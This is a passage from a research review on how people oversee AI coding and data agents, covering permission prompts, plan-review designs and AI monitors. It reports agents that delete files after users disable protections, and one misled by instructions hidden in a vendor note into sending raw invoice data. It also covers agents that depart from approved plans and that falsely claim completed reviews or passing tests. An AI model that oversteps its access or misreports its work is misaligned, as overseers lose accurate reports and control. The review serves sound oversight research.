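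The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

The group with fewer prompts did not do better, as it should have if too many prompts were the whole problem. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks. However, 18 actions leave little time for habituation, and bad requests were not rare, since seven of the actions were out of bounds. We can therefore infer little from Yan's result about a programmer on her two-hundredth prompt, but it does show that people can approve unwanted actions without being worn down first.

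Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 cases somebody had suffered harm, and the other reports described weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully repaired.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often in what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge the request, and in at least six both problems occurred. For instance, approving a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever is in that script, so even a fresh and attentive reviewer would have to open the file to judge the request.

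Most of the reports therefore involve missing or uninformative review, and fewer involve people who overlooked a clear warning. The researchers think that when prompts are uninformative, people learn to stop reading them and then switch them off. Users also remove protection for more practical reasons. One turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

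Public reports cannot show how often review works, because when a programmer refuses a bad command, no harm follows and nobody writes about it. Review was also the least common of the three sources of trouble in the reports, behind the AI model (168) and the software that runs it (218).

### Would planted errors keep reviewers alert?

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add fake ones to the X-ray images that screeners check. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe a system that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. It also records how many planted threats each screener finds, and EU rules require extra training for those who find too few.

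In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the principle on students who searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. The researchers added screens that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection of the letter that appeared more often on the added screens from 70.5% to 78.9% on the ordinary screens, with almost no increase in false alarms. The improvement for the other letter could have been due to chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared on the added screens.

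Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, but did not look at more shapes in total, which may explain the result. People seem to learn what to look for from planted targets more than they learn to search thoroughly. If a company planted disk-erasing commands, its programmers might therefore get good at spotting those commands but no better at questioning a rule for merging customer records.

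However, the planted item need not be identical to the real one. In an earlier experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles did not help them find guns. Errors planted in agents' plans should probably cover the main kinds of fault, such as a missing step, a false assumption and an action nobody requested. It is unclear whether practice on one false assumption helps a reviewer notice a different one.

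Planting can also make people more suspicious without improving their judgement. Chen and Howe asked volunteers to look for simulated tumours. They compared having two people examine each image, with a third settling disagreements, to having one person examine each image along with many extra images that always contained a tumour. The extra images raised both correct detections and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

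False alarms matter less for permission prompts than for breast screening. A false alarm in screening frightens the patient and may lead to further tests, while a programmer who wrongly stops a command loses a minute. Making reviewers more suspicious could therefore be worthwhile even if they get no better at telling safe commands from harmful ones, at least until needless stops are so frequent that people switch the prompts off.

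It is unclear how long the benefit of planted errors lasts. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners improved while threats were common and kept the improvement when threats became rare again. Chen and Howe cite studies in which the effect of such a period wore off within a few dozen images. If the effect fades that quickly, a yearly exercise would do little, and reviewers would need to encounter planted errors in their daily work.

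They would also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from their airport. About a third looked unrealistic, either because the threat seemed to pass through another object or because no terrorist would have put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners can then learn to spot the fake instead of the weapon. Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback is also risky, because a screener who learns that a threat was not planted may conclude that the bag is safe.

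The case for planted errors is stronger when the aim is to measure reviewers. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. But they found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items, so finding 90% of planted threats does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real ones.

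Scoring a reviewer fairly takes a lot of data. A screener had to see about 100 planted images before the scores could even roughly separate good performers from poor ones, and on average 214 before the scores reached the minimum reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend for decisions about someone's job. A programmer could feasibly see 100 planted permission prompts, since at a planting rate of 3% that would take about 3,300 prompts. Someone who reviews five plans a day, one in thirty of them with a planted error, would need 600 working days to see 100 planted errors.

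A company could still measure a team, since twenty such reviewers would together see 100 planted errors in 30 working days. That is enough for a first estimate of how many flawed plans get approved, but not of which reviewers approve them. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software would have to prevent approved errors from running. Outsiders may also want these figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that policymakers measure how reliably AI companies catch problems in their own agents' activity, with particular attention to the human reviewers. Planted errors would let policymakers calculate the share caught, because the total is known.

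## Which ways of presenting a plan help reviewers find its weak points?

A numbered list of steps rarely shows a reviewer what the agent assumed. Some of the remedies researchers have tried let people edit the plan and run it in stages, some mark its assumptions, some ask the reviewer questions before she can approve it, and one describes the combined effect of a series of actions.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which ways of presenting a plan work. In the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors. A better test is whether reviewers using a new design stop more flawed proposals while still accepting sound ones. Only some of the studies measured this.

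### Editing the plan and running it in stages

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which scientists plan literature research with an agent. A scientist highlights a question in her project notes, and the agent proposes several plans. The one she picks appears in the document as a bulleted list, which she can edit like any other text. She can assign each step to the agent or to herself. If she changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, the agent replaces them. She can run the plan all at once or one step at a time, and correct a step's output before the next step uses it.

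Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields did one task with Cocoa and another with a chat window connected to the same agent, spending about 25 minutes on each. They spent 15.2% of the Cocoa session correcting outputs or doing steps themselves, compared with 3.1% of the chat session asking for corrections. Only reading outputs took up 33.6% of the Cocoa session and 54.1% of the chat session. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of four out of five compared with three for the chat, but rated its results no more useful.

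Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps, added 12 and deleted four. People will therefore change a plan when it is easy to do so, but Feng and colleagues planted no errors, so we can't tell whether the changes removed any faults. The chat window had no editable plan, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of editing a plan from the benefit of having one. Editing did little to improve the flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues.

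Running the plan in stages is more promising, because it gives the reviewer evidence that a written plan lacks. One participant saw the results of a paper search, reran it for the journals and conferences he preferred, then changed the later steps. Two others checked the list of papers before letting the agent continue. Seven of the researchers also used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, and one said these pauses showed him "what parts of the process are good and which parts need work".

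The analyst at the mail-order firm could use the same method. If the agent ran only steps 1 and 2 of its plan, she could look at the groups of supposed duplicates before it merged anything, and she would notice a group with two first names. This works because grouping the records doesn't change them. She could not test a plan this way if its first step emailed every customer.

Magentic-UI, the browser agent that participants supervised in experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, also lets people edit a plan before the agent starts. But the experiments measured how well people judged the agent's finished answers, so they do not show whether editing a plan helps people find its flaws.

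### Marking what the plan rests on

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that works with Claude Code and Codex, after interviewing practitioners. It changes both what the agent writes in a plan and what the developer can do with the plan. Each plan opens by stating the intended result, what the agent will leave out, and which files and systems the agent inspected or could not reach.

The agent must also list its important assumptions and label each with its support: evidence in the project's code, a named outside source, or a test the agent will run later. It labels an assumption with no support as a mere assertion. For any assumption without evidence in the code, the agent must include either a later test or a note on what goes wrong if the assumption is false. After drafting the plan, the agent rereads it for assumptions it used but did not state.

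In the analyst's plan, such an entry might read: "Each email address belongs to one customer. No evidence found. If this is false, the merge will delete real customers." She would need to know very little about databases to object. But the entry appears only if the agent identifies the assumption, and the rereading is the only safeguard against it missing one.

The agent lists each important decision with the reason for it and the alternatives it rejected. It flags decisions that depart from the request or from usual practice, or that affect something sensitive such as security. Each phase of the plan ends with pass-or-fail criteria for the finished work. For most criteria, the agent gives the test command and the expected result. It marks the rest, such as whether a page looks right, as needing human judgement. Technical detail stays hidden until the reader opens it.

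The developer can attach a comment to any passage, reject an assumption or a decision, edit the text, or add a criterion. She sends all her changes back at once, and the agent produces a new version. An assumption counts as accepted unless she rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because they feared that developers would click through a long series of required confirmations reflexively, as they do with permission prompts.

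### Sixteen developers and two features

To test Waypoint, Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to plan two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users manually reorder the bookmarks in a list. Each developer planned one feature in Waypoint and the other in the ordinary plan mode of the same agent, which was Claude Code for half of them and Codex for the other half. They stopped planning when they thought the agent could carry out the plan reliably by itself.

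Getting from the first draft of a plan to acceptance took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan mode, including the time the agent spent revising. Developers sent plans back 21 times in each condition, but with Waypoint they asked for more each time. The researchers counted every separate request, question or approval and sorted them by purpose.

| Purpose | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
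|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence that the work is right | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software must do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Questions about the plan | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Layout or wording of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Instructions about how the agent should work | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a particular passage | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **83** | **54** |

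With Waypoint, 42% of the requests concerned verification or required behaviour, compared with 24% in the ordinary mode. Developers also spent less effort making the plan readable. One participant said the biggest help was not having to copy passages into the chat before commenting on them.

Part of the increase probably comes from the extra time. Developers made 35 requests about verification or behaviour in 288 minutes of review with Waypoint, or one every eight minutes. In the ordinary mode, they made 13 in 131 minutes, or one every ten. Anything that kept a developer at the plan for 18 minutes might have produced many of the same requests. But nobody told the developers how long to spend, so the format itself may have kept them reading.

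More requests for tests are a good sign, but developers can request tests without finding a flaw. The plans contained no planted errors, so the study does not show whether a developer using Waypoint would catch a false assumption more often than one reading a plain list. Neither design got every developer to take part, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer asked for nothing.

### More willing to approve, with no better quiz results

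Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes after using Waypoint than after using the ordinary plan mode, with average ratings of 3.88 and 3.38 out of five. They also reported more trust and a greater sense of control. Their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two tools, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. But when asked to compare the tools directly, 15 of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding.

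This looks like the effect of a polished plan, which makes people more confident without making them better informed. But the quiz is too crude to settle this. Participants answered its three questions from memory, and two of the questions were about the structure of the bookmark manager rather than the plan. With 16 participants, only a large difference would have shown up.

The developers' greater willingness also has a reasonable explanation. Someone who has corrected a requirement and added four tests has improved the plan, and she may reasonably approve it even if she knows no more about the code. Felder and colleagues similarly argue that a reviewer needs to be able to judge a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence but doesn't have to understand the whole codebase.

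That defence depends on the Waypoint plans having been better, and the implementation results only partly support that. The researchers had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. Every result passed every test of the required features, but so did 16 further attempts made without a plan. The tests were too easy to tell the plans apart. They did not cover the user interface, for instance, and one result from the ordinary mode passed them all even though the agent had skipped the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

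Waypoint did better on other measures. Its agents wrote an average of 7.6 new test cases, compared with 3.3 in the ordinary mode. No Waypoint agent broke an existing test, while two agents in the ordinary mode each broke one. The researchers also traced 51 developer requests that had become commitments in the accepted plans. Agents kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode.

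However, only the agents using Waypoint were instructed to check every criterion and record the evidence. Six of the seven broken commitments in the ordinary mode were tests, final checks or deliveries in small stages that the agent never carried out. In one of these six, the agent had promised to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original request, but ended the run without doing so. The gap therefore reflects the whole Waypoint process, including what the agent did after approval, and much of it may have nothing to do with the plan's layout.

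A more informative experiment would put a false assumption in some of the plans. If Waypoint works as intended, developers should become less willing to run those plans and more willing to run the others. The rise in average willingness is equally consistent with this and with developers approving every plan more readily.

### Making the reviewer think before she answers

Waypoint lets the developer decide whether to question an assumption. The opposite approach is to make her think before she can go on. Doctors have long used checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose, and psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. One kind is the forcing question, which the reviewer must answer before the software lets her continue.

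*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested an answer, and for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the computer appeared to be processing.

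When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% with a forcing device. The forcing device also raised the share of these cases in which people identified the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI got 49% right, so even with a forcing device, participants often followed the AI into mistakes they would probably have avoided alone.

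The forcing devices did not improve results overall: participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a device and 56% without one. They did much better with a device when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when it was right. A difference of that size could be chance. Both groups still did better than people without AI, who got 42% right.

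Buçinca and colleagues also found that people were best at resisting wrong suggestions when using the systems they liked and trusted least. But on average, participants were only slightly less keen to use a system with a forcing device, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was clear only among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, who were also the people the devices helped most. A company that chose its approval screen by user preference could easily discard the version that prevents the most errors.

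Choosing an ingredient is far simpler than judging a plan, but making people decide first addresses the problem Smith identified in flight planning, where people saw the computer's route too early. Before opening the agent's plan, the analyst could write down how she would recognise that two records belong to the same customer, without having to write a whole plan herself. If she wrote "same name and same address", the email rule in step 2 would immediately look strange to her.

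### Questions about assumptions and questions about failure

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing questions to whole plans. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan of four to six steps and the draft the AI had produced from it. Two of the plans were sound. Of the other three, one contained an unsuitable step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. Each flaw carried over into the draft.

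The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

- One group chose a step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in proposing it. They could pick from a short list, written by the model GPT-4o and including one decoy, or enter their own answer.
- Another group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both kinds of question, beginning with the assumptions.
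- The control group simply clicked "Proceed".

No answer counted as wrong, because the purpose was to make people think. Afterwards, all the participants wrote comments on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the comments identified the flaw.

People who answered the question about assumptions over-relied least, and those who answered the "what if" question over-relied most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from zero to one). For groups of this size, that means a gap of at most about 20 percentage points in how often people missed a flaw. The calculation treats each person's three answers as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

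The evidence is weaker for the comparison with the control group, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to add questions at all. People who answered the question about assumptions missed fewer flaws than people who were asked no question, but the difference was not statistically significant. The main analysis shows only that questions about assumptions work better than "what if" questions, which may have made reviewing worse. It does not establish Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that questions about assumptions reduce over-reliance.

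A further analysis in the paper's appendix adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. It gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the "what if" group. These figures are most likely reversed and show how often people were wrong. One sign of this is that the same analysis makes the flawed plans look easier to judge than the sound ones, while the unadjusted results show the opposite. If the figures are reversed, the case for asking about assumptions is stronger than the main analysis suggests, but if they are correct, asking made people less accurate. Someone with the original data could check this quickly.

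The question about assumptions did not add noticeably to the work. Overall mental load was about the same in all four groups, and people found this question less demanding than the two kinds together. Answering both kinds was not significantly better than answering either one or none, although participants rated the combination as the most helpful. They rated the "what if" question slightly higher than the question about assumptions, but the difference could be due to chance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each kind, six preferred the question about assumptions and four the "what if" question. There is therefore little evidence that people like "what if" questions better. It is safer to conclude that participants did not give their highest rating to the question that worked best.

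The interviews suggest that a question about assumptions can help by directing reviewers to specific steps. One participant had skimmed the draft and did not know where to begin checking it. The question led this person back to a step that turned out to depend on information missing from the source document. Five of the 12 participants had started with the draft instead of the plan, and the questions made them look at steps they had skipped.

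"What if" questions seem to take more effort and reveal fewer problems, because the reviewer has to invent a failure and then trace its effects through the rest of the plan. If the analyst asks what would happen if step 2 failed, she will probably imagine that the agent finds no duplicates and leaves the table unchanged. The real danger is that step 2 runs exactly as planned and merges a married couple's records. She is much more likely to notice this if she is asked what step 2 assumes.

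The list of possible answers may also have helped reviewers. A reviewer who reads "The AI assumed that no two customers share an email address" among the options doesn't have to think of it herself. This suggests that Waypoint's labelled assumptions might have a similar effect without a compulsory question. But a list that omits the crucial assumption could draw her attention away from it.

All of these participants could see the finished draft when they judged the plan. If the tidied minutes lacked a decision, they could notice that without working out that the plan lacked a step. The analyst has no merged table to look at when she approves the six steps. The questions may therefore help her less than they helped the participants, or they may help her more because she has no draft to distract her from the plan.

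### Stating the combined effect

Some dangers arise only from a combination of steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

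Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the outcome. It quoted the restriction, then stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, with links to the supporting log entries. It did not state whether the action broke the restriction.

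Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen, made 12 decisions apiece, or 960 in all. Half of the requests were harmful.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 (88%) | 38.6 seconds |
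| Same facts, arranged by outcome | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 (86%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Harmful approvals fell by 27 between the plainest screen and the full log, and by another ten when the facts were arranged by outcome. After adjusting for the type of task and other differences, the researchers estimated that this arrangement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement probably helps, but this study is too small to establish that. People also decided about five seconds faster with the arranged facts than with the log, which fits the idea that they had less to piece together themselves.

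Better information also made people less likely to approve legitimate requests. From the plainest screen to the last, approvals of legitimate requests fell by six percentage points, compared with 31 for harmful ones. General suspicion could therefore explain some of the fall in harmful approvals, but not much of it.

The new arrangement did not help with the most complex cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest screens. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain and suggest showing it as a diagram.

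In this experiment, people judged single actions during a run. The same principle can apply to a plan, because its steps also have a combined effect that isn't visible in any one of them. The analyst's plan could end with a forecast: "After step 5, about 6,700 customer records will no longer exist. In some of the merged groups, the first names differ." The agent can count both before it deletes anything. The forecast gives the analyst the evidence against the plan in a form she can judge from her knowledge of customers, so she doesn't have to work it out from the six steps.

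### Who supplies the facts, and what the extra minutes buy

The more promising designs all give the reviewer something narrower to judge than whether a plan is good, and it is small enough to check and specific enough for an error to be visible. Cocoa shows the output of one step, and Waypoint shows an assumption and its support. The question by Ghosh and colleagues is about the premise of a single step, and the screen by Hossain and colleagues shows an outcome beside the rule it might break.

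These presentations differ in where the narrower claim comes from, which may matter more than the layout. In Waypoint, the agent that wrote the plan also lists its assumptions. In the experiment on forcing questions, a language model wrote the possible answers. Such lists will tend to omit what the model overlooks, just as its explanations do. Cocoa shows what a step produced, and the outcome screen relies on separate software that records the agent's actions and ignores the agent's description of them. This software also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to coincide with the agent's. In a test without human reviewers, it recognised 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and reported the other six as undetermined.

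The main drawback is the time reviewers spend, and most of the studies provide little data on it. The sessions with Cocoa had a fixed length. Ghosh and colleagues report how demanding people found the questions but not how long people took to answer them. Buçinca and colleagues made one group wait 30 seconds for each suggestion, a delay that is tolerable for one plan but not for 200 permission prompts a day.

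The approval screen arranged by outcome took people 16.9 seconds longer per decision than the short description. If one request in 100 is harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment, the outcome screen prevents about one harmful approval per 325 requests, but adds about an hour and a half of reading and 19 needless refusals. That is worthwhile to prevent a leaked customer database, but probably not a misplaced file. The extra reading and refusals per harmful approval prevented are probably higher in practice, because people miss more harmful requests when they are rare.

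Waypoint added almost ten minutes to each review. Its agents also took 21.7 minutes to carry out a plan instead of 15.0, at a cost of $4.15 instead of $3.29. If an undetected flaw takes a developer an hour to repair, the longer review makes up for the added review time if it catches a flaw that a quick one would miss in at least one plan out of six. That is unlikely for a small bug fix, and one participant said he would go back to the ordinary plan mode for such work. The analyst could lose customer records that nobody can restore, so the extra ten minutes would be worthwhile for her even if they prevented such a loss only once in several hundred plans.

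## Does the agent do what the accepted plan said?

Often it does not, at least not step by step. Plan approval protects the analyst at the mail-order firm only if the agent then follows the plan or tells her where it didn't. Suppose she has corrected the plan so that two records count as one customer only when both the name and the email address match. She has also added a commitment: the agent must check that the total of unpaid invoices is the same before and after the merge. Once she accepts this plan, three things can still go wrong:

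- The agent departs from a step. It finds that many records have no name, and matches those on the email address alone.
- The agent fills in something the plan left open. It decides that "A. Berg" and "Anna Berg" are the same name.
- The agent reports work it did not do. It writes that the invoice totals agree, but it never added them up.

A log of the agent's commands would show that it never added up the invoices. The decision about "A. Berg" is harder to catch, because the plan has no rule about initials.

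### How often agents leave the plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix real bugs from GitHub. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and test the repair. The researchers ran four AI models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations of it.

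They scored each run on three measures between zero and one. The first two are the share of the plan's phases that occurred at all and the share that occurred in the right order. The last falls when the agent adds kinds of work that are not in the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean:

compliance = (phases × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, edits it and stops has completed two of the four phases, in the right order and with nothing added. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

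Three of the four models tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. All four fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan, and repeating the plan every five steps raised their success further. But they generally did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. When they had no plan, two of the models often wrote a test to reproduce the bug, but they did so less consistently when given a plan that left out only that phase. So if a reviewer overlooks a missing step, the agent may skip a precaution it would have taken without a plan. Part of the drop in success occurred because one model began to produce badly formed commands when the researchers changed its plan.

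The plan in these runs was a general workflow that came with the software, so nobody had reviewed it for the particular bug. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then act with the plan in view. A run counted as keeping the plan if the agent carried out every step that the researchers' software could check, in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of runs kept the plan on three of the four sets of tasks, and 42% to 68% did on the fourth.

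In a simulated household, agents kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. If each step had the same independent chance of being kept, we would expect agents to keep about 23% to 36% of the longer plans, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Longer plans may also be for harder tasks.

These percentages are rough. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, they agreed only modestly on whether the agent had followed its plan (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

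Developers' everyday sessions show the same tendency. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 recorded coding sessions, of which 2,646 contained both a stated plan and a log of actions. On average, agents abandoned 28% of the planned steps. The researchers sorted steps into only six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that edited the wrong file could still count as having done the planned edit. However, about a fifth of the "planned steps" in a hand-checked sample were not in the agent's text, which may have inflated the figure. Most of the plans were passing statements of intent that users had not necessarily approved.

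### When obeying the plan is the mistake

An agent writes its plan before it knows everything the work will reveal. Suppose the accepted plan is to keep the most recently updated record in each group of duplicates. While merging, the agent finds that a bulk import last week gave thousands of old records a new update date. If it follows the plan, it will keep outdated addresses and delete current ones.

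The bug-fixing runs contain real cases of this kind. Across the four models, agents fixed 96 bugs without a plan that they had failed to fix with the standard one. Many of these differences were chance, but 31 remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, an agent following the plan wrote a faulty test for the bug and then kept changing the code in a vain attempt to satisfy it. An agent without the plan skipped the test and repaired the code correctly. (The researchers suspect that the models may have seen some of these repairs during training.)

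Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no connection between how far an agent departed from its plan and whether the developer later changed or removed its code. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 1.35, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. Developers can also only correct the faults they notice. Still, the result suggests that many departures are harmless or even useful. Forbidding all of them would do more harm than good, but the person needs to know about the ones that matter.

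### Choices the user never saw

Finding the important choices in a long record is difficult, even for software built to do it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could pick out choices that a user should have had the chance to check. In one test, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents for 100 programming tasks, and the monitors had to identify the rules that the code followed but the documents no longer mentioned. In another, the researchers made 500 changes to programs' behavior, all of which passed the existing tests.

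The monitors knew that each program contained exactly five changes. Even so, their average scores for explaining the changes ranged from about 0.16 to 0.73 out of 1 when they used the researchers' method of grouping related evidence. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent filled in the details as the user would have wanted.

The last test used 100 real coding sessions. In 50 of them, a user later objected to something the agent had decided, and the monitors saw only the record up to that point. The other 50 contained nothing worth raising.

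| AI monitor | Flagged when it should, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Flagged when it should, grouped evidence | False alarms, grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna objected to nearly everything. GLM-5.3 did best, but if ten of 100 sessions each contained a choice worth raising, it would catch about five of those choices and raise 14 false alarms. When the monitors failed, they usually had the information they needed. In every miss that the researchers traced in the real sessions, the monitor had read the relevant evidence but had not recognised that it mattered.

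Sun and colleagues also gave a coding agent a review procedure and compared its work with and without it on five research tasks. In one, the agent compared two search methods on 24 problems. Its usual way of running them failed with a permission error, so it switched to another, which reused one stream of random numbers for all the problems instead of starting a new one for each. This made the comparison unfair. Without the procedure, the agent reported the switch but not the change in randomness. With the procedure, it noticed the change, fixed it and reran the experiment. The researchers chose tasks with known traps and ran each version once, so the study is more a demonstration than a measurement of the procedure's effect. But it shows that an agent can disclose a departure from the plan and still leave out the consequence the user cares about.

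### Reports of work that was not done

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 agent reports on real coding work against the records of that work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

When an agent's report is wrong, the agent has usually done some real work and overstated what it achieved. The researchers classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, starting from cases in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions. The agent overstated its success in 69% of them and misstated which actions it had taken, or when, in only 4%. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The user found out because the original request still showed conflicts. False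 statements about actions may be more common than 4%, because the sample includes only claims that users noticed were wrong, and a failed repair is easier to notice than a check that never happened.

There is good evidence that coding agents usually run their tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a 2026 comparison of four coding agents, the agents ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the author could read their commands. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give an example of an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files.

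Agents' reports of what they have read are much less reliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to vet mathematical proofs or decide whether a payments service was ready for release. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 409 of those runs it claimed a complete review, in 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, fewer than half of the claims of a complete review would have been true.

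Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to all agent work. Agents may be especially likely to make false claims about reading, because reading changes nothing that a user or a test could check later.

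An agent's report that it did not finish is more credible than a claim that it did. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, compared final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial work or failure.

Honest reports also leave out most of what the agent did. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them, and the average report mentioned about one action in 11. They also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. This would be a serious problem for a reviewer who checks the report against the plan, because the two would agree when the work had not followed the plan.

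Part of that pattern, however, follows from the definition of the measure. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of actions that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report cannot resemble the plan more than it resembles the log, however the agent wrote it. The correlation of 0.55 therefore overstates the evidence that agents describe their plans instead of their work.

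The studies of real sessions are also not fully independent of each other, because Yang and colleagues, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and Sun and colleagues all used SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code.

### Which changes need a new approval?

Sun and colleagues distinguish choices an agent must disclose from those merely worth disclosing. It must disclose a choice that breaks an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task, risks substantial rework, or would probably have changed the user's decision. These disclosure criteria also suggest when approval of a plan no longer covers what the agent is about to do.

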